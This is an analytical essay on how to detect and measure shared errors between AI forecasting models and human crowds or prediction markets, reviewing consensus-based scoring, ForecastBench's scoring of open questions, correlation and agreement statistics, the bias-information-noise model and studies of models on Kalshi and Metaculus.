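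The argument that scoring forecasters against the consensus rewards honesty starts with each forecaster doing some research and arriving at an estimate that is noisy but centred on the truth. That estimate is their best guess of both the truth and the others' average answer, because the others' estimates are centred on the same truth. So the forecaster should report it whether they care about accuracy or only about the prize. This requires the estimates to be unbiased and, given the truth, independent of one another. Forecasters could also agree without doing any work, for example by all answering zero. The paper shows that this stops being an equilibrium if everyone knows that at least one forecaster always works hard, and if they expect that others who work hard will reach the same answer.

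Now suppose that every estimate is centred on the truth plus a shared error. Each forecaster's own estimate is still their best guess of the others' forecasts, so both groups settle on the wrong answer and everyone scores well. A forecaster who notices the error will lose money by correcting for it, unless they expect the other group to notice it too.

Karger and colleagues discuss a case in which one forecaster has read an untranslated article that the others are unlikely to find. They propose using large teams to address this. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But if they all search in English with the same search engine, they will tend to find it or miss it together, and the chance that they all miss it could be close to 90%. Fifty runs of the same language model with the same search tool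 would have the same weakness. Karger and colleagues also respond to the worry that forecasters might expect their peers to be biased, saying that forecasters with strong records are well calibrated. But those records come from questions that resolved, so they are weaker evidence of calibration on questions that can't be resolved.

The method did well in an experiment with 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast things like oil prices and COVID-19 cases a few weeks ahead. Some could win a prize for accuracy, others could win one for coming close to the forecasts of a superforecaster panel, and a control group entered a random draw. On a standardised scale where lower is better, the median error was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the closeness group and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which also included the ranges people gave around their central forecasts,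 the accuracy group did a little better than the closeness group (−0.61 against −0.51, p = 0.03).

One experiment suggests that people who try to match experts work about as hard at finding the truth as people who are paid to find it. The experiment measured accuracy against real outcomes, so it doesn't show that closeness to a panel identifies the best forecasters. In a second study, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters estimated the effects of 13 pandemic policies, and their forecasts converged. The method pays people to converge, so this is weak evidence that they were right. The study also compared the teams' ranking of the policies with later research on the policies' effects, which is a better check because it did not depend on what the other team thought.

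### Open questions on ForecastBench

ForecastBench originally used the crowd forecast as a proxy for the outcome on market questions that were still open. If a model failed to answer one, Karger and colleagues filled in the crowd forecast from the day forecasts were due, and acknowledged that some people might find this too generous. The missing answer would get a nearly perfect score as long as the question stayed open and the crowd forecast changed little.

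The benchmark paper defended scoring against the crowd on the grounds that the crowd's forecasts tend toward the truth over time. This defence is stronger than it may seem, because the benchmark compared an old forecast with a newer consensus. If a false report misled both the model and the crowd in July, the crowd may have corrected its error by October, which would leave the model's July forecast far from the consensus. In the earlier example, the rival scores better than the model once the crowd has corrected about 70% of the shared error. Events between July and October will also have changed the crowd's forecast, but on average that worsens the model's and the rival's scores equally.

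The defence is weakest where little happens to correct the crowd. On the Mars question, a mistaken consensus could last for years, and a model that shares the mistake would keep its good score throughout. Testers would most like a substitute for the outcome on long-term questions, where the crowd's errors can also persist longest.

Averaging scores on open and resolved questions could also make a forecaster look better simply because more of its questions are still open. Suppose the crowd gives an event 10% and a model gives it 15%. While the question is open, the model is scored on its squared distance from the crowd, which is 0.0025. If 10% is the correct probability, its expected Brier score after the question resolves is 0.0925, because that score includes the randomness of the outcome.

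The mixture also makes it hard to tell what a model gained from seeing the market price. In Karger and colleagues' early results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.107 on market questions with the price and 0.133 without it, using the same type of prompt. The price probably made its forecasts more accurate, but it also moved them closer to the crowd forecasts that the benchmark used to score open questions. The average does not separate the two effects.

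ForecastBench now appears to score market questions only once they have resolved. The difficulty adjustment for market questions that Bastani and colleagues described in October 2025 requires an outcome. In August 2026, Dominus recalculated the superforecasters' Brier Index on market questions from resolved questions alone and got 75.58, while the published figure was 75.6. The two figures would be unlikely to match so closely if open questions still counted.

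## How can shared error be measured?

Shared error is hard to measure because nobody observes the best available probability, q. Once a set of questions has resolved, a tester has the model's forecasts, the consensus and the outcomes. Researchers can compare these in several ways, but most give high values even for forecasters who share no error.

We can check this with an invented example. Suppose q is 0.2 on half of the questions and 0.8 on the other half. A model and a market each miss q by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, and their misses are unrelated. (We can ignore the few forecasts that would fall below 0 or above 1.) The shared error is therefore zero, so a good measure should be at or near zero.

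### Correlations

The simplest measure is the correlation between the two sets of forecasts. A tester can calculate it while questions are still open because it doesn't require outcomes. In the test case it is 0.90, because both forecasts give high probabilities to likely events and low ones to unlikely events. Any two good forecasters will have highly correlated forecasts, so a low correlation is more informative than a high one. If q varies a lot and the correlation is low, at least one of the forecasts must often be far from q.

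In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) compared five models on 113 Metaculus questions using a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is zero when two models give the same probability and grows as their forecasts move apart. They call several leading models highly correlated, and explain in a footnote that they are referring to the models' predicted probabilities. Correlated probabilities alone don't show that the models make the same mistakes.

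A second approach is to correlate signed errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, does this for pairs of language models. To see what this picks up, write the two errors as

model's signed error = (q − o) + a

market's signed error = (q − o) + b

where o is the outcome, and a and b are the amounts by which the two forecasts depart from q. Both errors contain the same q − o. Its average square is q(1 − q), which is the outcome noise. If q takes account of everything the forecasters knew, their departures from it are unrelated to q − o, which gives

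covariance of signed errors = mean of q(1 − q) + covariance of a and b

Only the second term involves shared error. In the test case, the first term is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and the second is zero. Each forecaster's error has a variance of 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17, so the correlation is 0.16/0.17, or about 0.94. If two forecasters say 50% before every toss of a fair coin, which is the best possible forecast, their errors are both +0.5 or both −0.5, and the correlation is exactly 1.

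On a yes-or-no question, the outcome alone determines the sign of a forecast's error. Every forecast above 0% is too high if the answer is no, and every forecast below 100% is too low if the answer is yes. Two forecasters therefore almost always miss the outcome in the same direction, so the direction is informative only when we compare their forecasts with q.

The correlation also rises as forecasters improve. If the model and the market in the test case halve their private errors to 5 points, it rises from 0.94 to 0.98. So when more accurate forecasters have more correlated signed errors, their accuracy alone may explain it. The correlation also can't detect a constant shared bias, because it doesn't depend on average errors. If two forecasters both overstate every probability by 10 points, their correlation is the same as if neither did. Spiro reports each model's mean signed error separately,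 which would show such a bias.

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) correlated absolute errors, the size of each miss regardless of direction. Its correlations between models and market prices ranged from 0.19 to 0.41. We can't compare these directly with Spiro's average of 0.77 between pairs of models, because the two studies used different measures on different pairs of forecasters. Absolute errors also contain outcome noise, since an upset gives every forecaster a large error. In the test case, the correlation between absolute errors is 0.85.

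Absolute errors do have one advantage on true toss-ups, where outcome noise drops out of their covariance because both outcomes are equally far from q. Suppose one forecaster says 40% before every toss of a fair coin and another says 60%. Their signed errors have a correlation of 1, even though the forecasts depart from q in opposite directions. Their absolute errors have a correlation of −1, because whenever one misses by 0.4 the other misses by 0.6. If both say 60%, both correlations are 1. However, a tester can't tell which questions are true toss-ups. Picking markets priced at 50% doesn't work, because the price may be wrong. The market's absolute error would also be 0.5 on every question, so its correlation with a forecaster's absolute error would be undefined.

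### Counting right and wrong answers

We can also ask how often the model is wrong when the market is wrong, counting a forecast as wrong if it gave more than 50% to something that didn't happen. In the test case, the model is wrong on about 20% of all questions, but on 99% of those where the market is wrong. Both forecasters nearly always back the favourite, so an upset makes both of them wrong. The figure is useful to someone who hopes the model will warn them when the market is mistaken, but it can't distinguish bad information from bad luck. It also treats forecasts of 51% and 99% as the same mistake. (Whether the model adds information to the price is a separate question, which testers can study by measuring the gain in log-likelihood.)

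*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time. This measure is informative when a question has several wrong answers. On a yes-or-no question there is only one, so the figure would always be 100%.

With more than two forecasters, a tester can count how many are wrong on each question and compare the counts with what independent errors would produce. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) does this for simulated markets of ten AI agents trading on 50 questions. The benchmark is a binomial distribution with a rate of 44%, under which all ten agents would be right, or all ten wrong, on only about one question in 300. Such results were far more common in the experiment.

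That rules out ten agents making independent errors at the same rate on every question, but the questions may have differed in difficulty. Suppose each agent has a 5% chance of being wrong on each question in one half of the set and an 83% chance on each question in the other half, for an average of 44%. Even if the agents' errors on any given question are independent, all ten will be right or all ten wrong on about 38% of questions.

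Two accurate forecasters will often be right together by chance, and some measures adjust for this. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency, which researchers developed to compare image classifiers with people. It is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Shared error can be measured with a score that compares two models' observed agreement with their expected agreement. Observed agreement is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is what that share would be if each model kept its accuracy but made its errors on a random set of questions. For two models that are 90% accurate, it is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than expected, and 1 means they agree perfectly.

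Goel and colleagues' version, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), distinguishes between different wrong answers and uses the models' probabilities. If two models give probabilities f and g that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, then answers drawn at random from their forecasts would match with probability fg + (1 − f)(1 − g). Observed agreement is the average of this probability across questions. Expected agreement is given by the same formula, with f and g replaced by the average probability each model gave to the correct answer.

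Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 language models on multiple-choice exams and found that more capable models from different developers made more similar mistakes. A well-informed model could know the answer to an exam question, so there is little or no outcome noise. In forecasting, even the best-informed forecasters will be wrong about the same upsets. Neither error consistency nor CAPA adjusts for this, because both assume that independent forecasters would be wrong on different questions. In the test case, error consistency is 0.99 and CAPA is 0.26.

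The table compares the test case with a version in which each forecaster is just as accurate, but half the variance in their departures from q comes from a common source.

| Measure | No shared error | Half of the error variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of forecasts | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Correlation of signed errors | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Correlation of absolute errors | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Model wrong when market is wrong | 99% | 99% |
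| Error consistency | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CAPA | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Correlation of departures from q | 0 | 0.5 |

Only the last row measures shared error directly, and a tester can't calculate it without knowing q. Of the other measures, the correlation of absolute errors changes the most, but a tester who finds 0.93 on real questions doesn't know whether to compare it with 0.85 or another value.

### From Brier scores to shared error

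Even if a study doesn't report how two forecasters' errors were related, we can often work it out from their Brier scores and the average squared difference between their forecasts. Call the signed errors x and y. Subtracting one from the other cancels the outcome, so x − y is just the difference between the forecasts. Squaring gives

(x − y)² = x² + y² − 2xy

and averaging over the questions and rearranging gives

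mean of xy = ½ × (Brier A + Brier B − mean squared disagreement)

For any set of resolved questions, the mean product of two forecasters' signed errors is exactly half the difference between the sum of their Brier scores and their mean squared disagreement. If the Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.10 and the mean squared disagreement is 0.05, the mean product is ½ × (0.16 + 0.10 − 0.05) = 0.105. If both forecasters' errors average about zero, the correlation between their errors is about 0.105/√(0.16 × 0.10), or 0.83.

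Over many questions, the 0.105 is the sum of the outcome noise and the mean product of the departures from q. That mean product is the shared error, var(s) in the earlier notation. We can't observe the outcome noise, but we can calculate how much shared error each possible value would imply.

| Outcome noise | A's excess error | B's excess error | Shared error | Correlation of departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
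| 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.57 |
| 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.035 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.055 | 0.74 |

Every row fits the same Brier scores, disagreement and correlation (0.83). Outcome noise makes up 86% of the 0.105 in the first row and less than half of it in the last.

In this example, at least 0.005 of the 0.105 must be shared error, because outcome noise is part of both Brier scores and so can't exceed the lower one, 0.10. More generally, two forecasters must share some error if their mean squared disagreement is smaller than the gap between their Brier scores. If B always gave the right probability, the disagreement would consist entirely of A's error and would equal the gap of 0.06. The actual disagreement is only 0.05, so B must have made some of A's mistakes. With few questions, chance could also produce such a result.

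The test is often inconclusive. If the Brier scores were 0.11 and 0.10 and the disagreement were still 0.05, the mean product of the errors would be 0.08, all of which could be outcome noise.

### A later price in place of q

One way to reduce outcome noise is to measure errors against a good estimate of q instead of the outcome. Keck and Tang (2020) did this with betting odds in *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*. They asked 98 people for the probabilities of a win, draw or loss in 48 matches at the 2018 World Cup. Some had to answer by intuition within ten seconds, some had to analyse each match, and a control group had no special instructions. Keck and Tang then calculated how far each forecast was from the probability implied by the odds. The correlation between two people's deviations averaged 0.79 to 0.90 within a group, but 0.41 between an intuitive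 and an analytical forecaster.

Errors in the odds affect these correlations, but match results don't. If the odds for a team are 5 points too high, everyone's deviation for that team is 5 points too low, which looks like a shared error. If the public and the bookmakers overrate the same team, subtracting the odds removes an error they share.

The odds also can't serve as the reference when the market is one of the two forecasters, because the market's deviation from itself is always zero. A later price from the same market avoids this problem, and traders may have corrected some of the shared error by then. But the later price also reflects news that nobody could have predicted, which shifts it away from both earlier forecasts in the same direction.

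Suppose the shared error is typically 10 points, a variance of 0.01, and that traders have corrected half of it by the time of the later price. The other half is still in the later price and cancels out, so the model and the earlier price both appear to be off by only 5 points, and the shared error contributes 0.0025 to the mean product. If news has typically moved the right probability by 5 points, it also adds 0.0025. The tester therefore measures 0.005, which is half the true value, and half of the measured amount comes from news. The news still adds far less noise than the 0.16 that outcomes would add in the test case.

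Waiting longer gives traders more time to correct the shared error but also lets in more news, and once the question resolves, the later price is the outcome itself. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this trade-off with simulated events whose true probabilities are known. As an estimate of the true probability, the price at the time of the question had the most bias and the least variance, the outcome had the least bias and the most variance, and an intermediate price fell in between. A tester could calculate the mean product with several later prices, but a rise over time could come from either the correction of a shared error or the arrival of news. Like scoring against a later price, the method works worst on long-running questions such as the Mars landing.

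### A simulated benchmark

Another option is to simulate forecasters who share no error and compare them with the real ones. The tester assigns a probability q to every question and draws each outcome at random with that probability. They then create two sets of forecasts by adding independent noise to q, just enough to match each real forecaster's Brier score. They calculate the correlation of signed errors, or any other measure, and repeat the whole simulation about a thousand times. If the real correlation is higher than nearly all of the simulated ones, independent errors are a poor explanation for it.

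The answer depends on the values chosen for q. For the pair with Brier scores of 0.11 and 0.10, if the chosen values imply an outcome noise of 0.08, the simulation reproduces their disagreement of 0.05 without any shared error. If they imply 0.06, the real forecasters agree more than the simulated ones, and their shared error comes out at 0.02. Using the market price as q assumes that the market makes no errors, which rules out shared error from the start. It is safer to try several plausible sets of values and report how much the result changes.

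It also helps to simulate forecasters with a known amount of shared error, to check that the test would detect it. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) describes a convenient method for right-or-wrong answers. For each question, every model j gets a hidden score

Z = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξ

where U is a random number common to all the models and ξ is a separate one for each model. A threshold on the hidden score then determines whether the model is wrong. The thresholds set each model's error rate, and ρ sets how strongly their errors go together. When someone fits this to real forecasts, however, U stands for whatever makes the models wrong together, which may be a misleading article or an upset nobody could have foreseen.

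### Bias, information and noise

Another approach is the bias-information-noise (BIN) model, which Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) introduce in *Bias, Information, Noise* with a game. A researcher tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters estimate the chance of two heads. Someone who knows nothing more should say 25%. A forecaster who has seen the first toss says 50% after heads and 0% after tails. Her forecasts vary with the outcome, so the variation is information. If the researcher has shown her an unrelated toss by mistake, her forecasts vary just as much, but the variation is noise. Someone who thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time has a bias.

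Now suppose two forecasters have both seen the same toss. Their forecasts agree perfectly whether they saw the first toss, and so share information, or the unrelated one, and so share an error. Only the first toss helps to predict the outcomes, so comparing the forecasts with the outcomes over many rounds shows which toss they saw.

To apply the idea to real events, the model assumes that an event happens if a hidden quantity Z*, the sum of all relevant signals, is above zero. Z* has a variance of 1. Each forecaster has an imperfect reading of it, Z, and turns that reading into a probability. Then

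bias = mean of Z − mean of Z*

information = covariance of Z and Z*

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*

Satopää and colleagues estimated bias, information and noise for groups in the tournament that produced the superforecasters. Information runs from 0, for a forecaster who knows nothing useful, to 1, for one who knows everything. Thirty days before the questions resolved, superforecasters had an information score of 0.60 and a noise score of 0.28, compared with 0.32 and 1.02 for untrained individuals. The questions were worded so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. Untrained individuals overestimated the chance of change, with a bias of 0.36, while the superforecasters' bias was close to zero.

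Fitting the model to forecasts from AI and a human crowd would show, for example, whether both overestimate change. The model separates this kind of shared bias from the information they have in common. But it uses a single number for bias across all questions. If hopeful reports push both forecasts too high on a ceasefire, and gloomy reports push both too low on an election, the errors cancel out in the bias estimate and the model treats them as noise.

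BIN doesn't fully separate shared noise from shared information either. It estimates how strongly two forecasters' readings vary together, but Satopää and colleagues note that this covariance "can stem from shared information or noise". A tester can sometimes work out a minimum for the shared noise. If the model has an information score of 0.3 and the market 0.4, they can share at most 0.3 of information. A covariance of 0.5 would mean that at least 0.2 is shared noise, if noise comes from irrelevant signals as in the coin game. A covariance of 0.25 could be all information or all noise.

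Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging improves forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. Most of the noise that remains in a large group's average must therefore be shared.

The model also assumes that its hidden quantities are normally distributed, that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise, and that events are independent. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, applied BIN to language models they had trained with different scoring rules. A model trained on the Brier score and one trained on the log score had almost the same Brier score (0.1648 and 0.1653), but BIN attributed more information to the first and less noise to the second. The difference persisted when they repeated the training with other random seeds. The improvements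 BIN implied differed from the measured ones by one or two per cent of the untrained model's Brier score, so a small estimated component could reflect a poor fit.

### Related questions and common shocks

Any of these measures can mislead if many questions depend on the same event. Suppose a benchmark has 20 questions about the effects of a possible war, such as whether oil will pass a certain price or a shipping route will close. All 20 will resolve as yes if the war starts and as no if it doesn't. The chance of war is 30%, and a model and a market both correctly give 30% on every question. If the war starts, both have 20 signed errors of −0.7. A tester who treated the questions as independent would calculate the chance of this as less than one in ten billion and wrongly conclude that both forecasters badly underestimated the risk, although all 20 errors came from one event that had a 30%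 chance.

A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much information related questions contain. If n questions come in groups of m, and the correlation within a group is r, they are worth about

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent questions. A hundred questions in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth about 18. The correlation that matters is that of whatever the tester is averaging, such as the products of signed errors.

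Repeated forecasts of the same event cause the same problem. Lee and colleagues had 750 forecasts per model, but these covered only 150 markets, each forecast at five points in time and each with a single outcome. They reported p-values below one in a million for all their correlations. With 150 independent observations, the p-value for the smallest correlation, 0.19, would be about 0.02.

To get a realistic margin of error, a tester can use a bootstrap that resamples whole events. They first group the questions that depend on the same event. If there are 60 groups, they draw 60 at random, allowing repeats, and keep each group's outcomes, dates and predictions from both forecasters together. They repeat this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results gives an approximate confidence interval. Turtel and colleagues resampled questions instead of events, keeping a model's five forecasts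 on each question together, which is enough if the questions are unrelated.

Deciding which questions belong together takes judgment. Questions about oil and shipping may look separate until a war affects both. Satopää and colleagues checked more than 1,200 pairs of events in each group of forecasters and found an average correlation of 0.12 between forecasts for the two events in a pair. They considered this low enough to treat the events as independent, but warned that economic events can be far more closely related.

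Financial forecasts show how far the effective sample can shrink. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) recorded daily Buy and Sell calls from three language models on 24 large US stocks, most of them in technology. The models almost always said Buy, so they were right together when a stock rose and wrong together when it fell, and the correlation of their errors was 0.96. Claude alone made 930 scorable calls, but on only 160 dates. Zhang scored each call by the stock's price 20 trading days later, so those dates contain only about eight non-overlapping periods, and in each period the stocks tended to move with the market.

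Zhang therefore used a block bootstrap, which resamples whole stretches of time so that overlapping calls stay together. With so few separate periods, even the resulting intervals are rough. The data also include only one large sell-off, in October and November 2026. Resampling can repeat that sell-off or leave it out, but it can't show how the models would do in a different one.

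## Do AI forecasters make the same errors as human crowds, and why?

AI forecasters and human crowds share some errors, but nobody yet knows how many. In the most direct comparison, the errors of ten language models overlapped only modestly with those of market prices. In another study, three models and a human crowd both overestimated how much would happen, especially in technology. Neither study tested the systems that caught up with the best human forecasters in 2026, which may share more or fewer errors with people.

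### Ten models and Kalshi prices

Lee and colleagues compared language models' forecasts with prices on Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet real money on yes-or-no questions. They used 150 markets, 30 each in politics, sports, macroeconomics, finance, and science and technology. The busiest market had $41 million in trading, but the median was only $35,000. Each model forecast every market at five points, from 1% to 99% of the way through the market's life.

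The models did not receive the price, though a web search could have found an article that quoted it. Every market resolved after October 2025, the latest training cutoff any developer had stated, and the search tool returned only pages dated before the forecast. The table shows results with search. Skill is 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the price's, so a positive number means the model beat the price.

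| Model | Skill at 1% | Skill at 99% | Overall skill | Correlation with the price's absolute errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.17 | −0.83 | −0.07 | 0.21 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +0.12 | −0.94 | −0.21 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.09 | −0.96 | −0.25 | 0.34 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.00 | −0.91 | −0.27 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.08 | −0.73 | −0.31 | 0.34 |
| Kimi K2 | +0.01 | −0.82 | −0.37 | 0.29 |
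| Trinity Large | −0.13 | −1.72 | −0.50 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | −0.06 | −1.16 | −0.51 | 0.26 |
| Intellect-3 | −0.06 | −1.74 | −0.53 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.13 | −1.33 | −0.62 | 0.26 |

Four models beat the price at the start, but none did at the end. Lee and colleagues suggest that a new market has few traders, so a model that searches the web can find public information that the price doesn't yet reflect. Later, traders react to news faster than a model that searches only occasionally. The late figures also look worse than they are, because the price's Brier score is probably very small by then, so a small absolute gap becomes a large ratio.

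Correlations of 0.19 to 0.41 are low, given that outcome noise alone produced 0.85 in the previous section's invented example. The traders therefore probably didn't share most of the models' errors on Kalshi. A low average doesn't rule out a few markets where the models and the traders were wrong for the same reason.

Claude differed from the market price by more than 20 percentage points in 303 of its 750 forecasts. It won 80.9% of the 68 disagreements where the price was between 40% and 60%, and 65.4% of the 52 where the price was 10 to 20 points away from 50%. But it won only 19.8% of the 81 where the price was below 10% or above 90%.

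If the prices near 50% had been right, Claude should have won only about half of those disagreements. It did much better, so in many of these markets Claude did not share the price's error. Some of the advantage may come from leaks, since websites update old pages and a date filter doesn't always catch the updates.

The 19.8% win rate is also better than it looks, if a win means having the smaller error. If the price is 5% and Claude forecasts 30%, Claude can win only if the event happens. If prices this extreme were accurate, Claude would win less than 10% of the time, but it won about twice that often. However, its forecasts were too far from the price, and its Brier score in these cases was 72% higher. The result is also uncertain because the 16 wins could come from as few as four markets, each counted up to five times.

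### One system and one crowd

*TimeSeek* doesn't report signed errors, but we can work out how they were related for the older system in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), which had a Brier score of 0.179 against the human crowd's 0.149. A weighted average, with 80% of the weight on the crowd, scored 0.146. For any weighted average of two forecasts,

Brier score of the average = 0.2 × 0.179 + 0.8 × 0.149 − 0.2 × 0.8 × mean squared disagreement

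so the mean squared disagreement was about 0.056. Using the formula from the previous section, the mean product of their signed errors was about ½ × (0.179 + 0.149 − 0.056) = 0.136, and the correlation was roughly 0.83.

Outcome noise alone could produce a figure that high. The published scores show only that the noise was at most 0.149, the crowd's own score. If it was 0.136, there was no shared error. If it was 0.12, the shared error was 0.016, and the two forecasters' departures from the best available probability had a correlation of about 0.4. If it was 0.10, the correlation was about 0.6.

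### Do better models err more like the crowd?

As models improve, their forecasts usually become more correlated with those of a good crowd. This can happen without any shared error. In the invented example, where the best available probability is always 0.2 or 0.8, suppose the crowd typically misses that probability by 10 points and the models' errors are independent of the crowd's. The forecasts of a model that typically misses by 15 points have a correlation of 0.85 with the crowd's, which rises to 0.94 for a model that misses by 5 points. The better model agrees more with the crowd because its forecasts are closer to the best available probability, which the crowd's forecasts also track.

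A model that is only getting closer to the truth can't get arbitrarily close to the crowd, because the crowd makes errors. If the crowd typically misses the true probability by 10 percentage points, its excess error is 0.01, and a perfect forecaster's mean squared distance from the crowd is also 0.01. A model closer to the crowd than that must share some of its error. This test requires knowing the crowd's excess error, which we can estimate only roughly from outcomes.

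The Kalshi results don't show a clear relationship between accuracy and similarity to the market. Across the ten models, the correlation between overall skill and the last column of the table is about 0.22, which could easily be chance. Claude was the most accurate model, but its errors were among the least like the price's. Without Claude, the correlation rises to about 0.55, which could still be chance with only nine models. Intellect-3 was among the least accurate models and its errors were the least like the price's, so differing from the market doesn't by itself make a model accurate.

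On Metaculus, the bots' forecasts probably moved closer to the professionals' forecasts as the bots improved. That would happen whether the bots were learning to avoid errors or to make the same errors as the professionals.

### Three models on Metaculus questions

Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 Metaculus questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025. The models saw each question and its background, had no access to news, and had to answer with a single number. The correlation between their signed errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Spiro concludes that the three work like "a single oracle with noise".

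Outcome noise explains only part of the average correlation of 0.77. The correlations, Brier scores and average errors that Spiro reports imply that the mean product of GPT-4o's and Claude's errors is about 0.142. Outcome noise accounts for at most about 0.084 of this, because the Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions. The rest, at least 0.058, must come from errors that both models made relative to what the crowd could have known.

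Some of these errors occurred only because the models lacked the same information. If a government fell a week before a forecast, the crowd had read about it and the models had not. Such errors are good evidence that the models erred together, but not that they erred with the crowd. Even Claude, the most accurate of the three models, had a Brier score of 0.161, almost twice the crowd's.

Spiro compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found between the errors of people in a crowd. That comparison is probably unfair, because on yes-or-no questions outcome noise alone would often push the correlation between two people with some skill above 0.3. The lower figures may therefore come from a different kind of estimate.

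The models may also have learned some of the answers in training. Spiro flagged 154 questions on which all three models gave the correct outcome a probability above 95%, and the average correlation was almost the same without them (0.78). But this filter also removes questions that were easy to forecast, and it keeps those where only one or two models had learned the answer. On the remaining 414 questions, GPT-4o scored 0.242 and Gemini 0.248, barely better than answering 50% every time. Any errors they shared may be a poor guide to those of the much better forecasters of late 2026.

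Spiro's third study compares models with people more directly. It sorts questions into five topics and calculates the average signed error for each, given here in percentage points. A positive number means the forecasts were too high, and the number of questions is in brackets.

| Topic | Models | Crowd, questions resolved before November 2022 | Crowd, questions resolved later |
|---|---|---|---|
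| Technology | +24.9 | +25.0 (16) | −8.1 (8) |
| Society | +16.7 | +13.3 (31) | +2.7 (15) |
| Health | +12.1 | −1.6 (34) | +16.8 (6) |
| Economics | +7.9 | +0.1 (20) | +1.7 (11) |
| Geopolitics | +7.4 | +6.8 (90) | −6.5 (19) |

The models' biases have a correlation of 0.87 with the crowd's earlier biases. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so the crowd can't have got those earlier biases from it. Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training data.

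Five topics are very few for a correlation, and the p-value was 0.053. Much of the result depends on technology, without which the correlation falls to about 0.55. Technology had only 16 questions in the earlier period. With so few, the share that resolve as yes can easily be ten points lower by chance than good forecasts would imply, and any shortfall makes both the models and the crowd look too optimistic.

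This may also explain why the resemblance later disappeared, with a correlation of −0.28 for questions resolved after November 2022. The table has only one column for the models, which seems to cover both periods, and about three quarters of the questions are from the earlier period. The models' column therefore shares more outcomes with the crowd's earlier column than with its later one. Spiro suggests that forecasters may have learned to correct for AI overconfidence, but Spiro's test found that the change was consistent with chance.

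### What could cause shared errors

Shared training text is the most obvious explanation, and Spiro's third study is consistent with it but doesn't establish it. Spiro also suggests that training on human ratings makes models more alike, and that their similar architectures may matter. Both would make models resemble one another, but there is less reason to expect them to make models resemble a human crowd.

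Work outside current affairs shows that models trained on human writing don't always make the same errors as people. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* compared language models with human experts at predicting the results of neuroscience research. The models agreed more with one another than with the experts. The models were more accurate overall, but adding a person to a team of models always improved the team's predictions.

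*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* found a similar advantage when it combined physicians' diagnoses with those of five language models. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, a summary from the research cluster Science of Intelligence, attributes this kind of gain to people and AI making systematically different errors. When the AI failed, a person often knew the right diagnosis. Shared errors could well be more common in forecasting, because physicians and neuroscientists have years of practical experience to draw on, while someone forecasting an election in a distant country may know only what the newspapers have published.

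Another possible cause is that models and people rely on the same recent news. Halldórsson (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Prediction Markets*, gave several models the same articles from one news service and compared their forecasts with live Polymarket prices. The average of the models' forecasts was less accurate than the price. Halldórsson suggests that the models' errors didn't cancel out because the models were all given the same articles. This is plausible, but the thesis didn't give different models different articles to test it. Spiro's three models were given no news and still made errors in common.

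News can cause an error that models share with a market only if it also misleads the traders. On Kalshi's political markets, GPT-5.2 was almost as accurate as the market price without search, with a skill of −0.005, but with search its skill fell to −0.484. The price was the same in both versions, so search seems to have led GPT-5.2 into errors that the traders mostly avoided. Search made seven of the ten models worse on politics, although it made all ten better on sports and macroeconomics. Each topic had only 30 markets, so the political result may not hold more widely.

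Lee and colleagues could test the news explanation further with the forecasts they already have. If the same articles misled the models and the traders, the models' errors should correlate more strongly with the market price's errors when the models can search than when they can't. Greater accuracy would also raise the correlation, so the test would have to adjust for that.

There is better evidence that AI forecasters lean towards yes. In Spiro's data, GPT-4o's forecasts were too high by 11.8 points on average, Gemini's by 14.0 and Claude's by 7.1. Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, found the same lean in twelve older models, whose average forecast was 57% although only 14 of the 31 events happened. Schoenegger and colleagues compare this to acquiescence bias, people's tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says.

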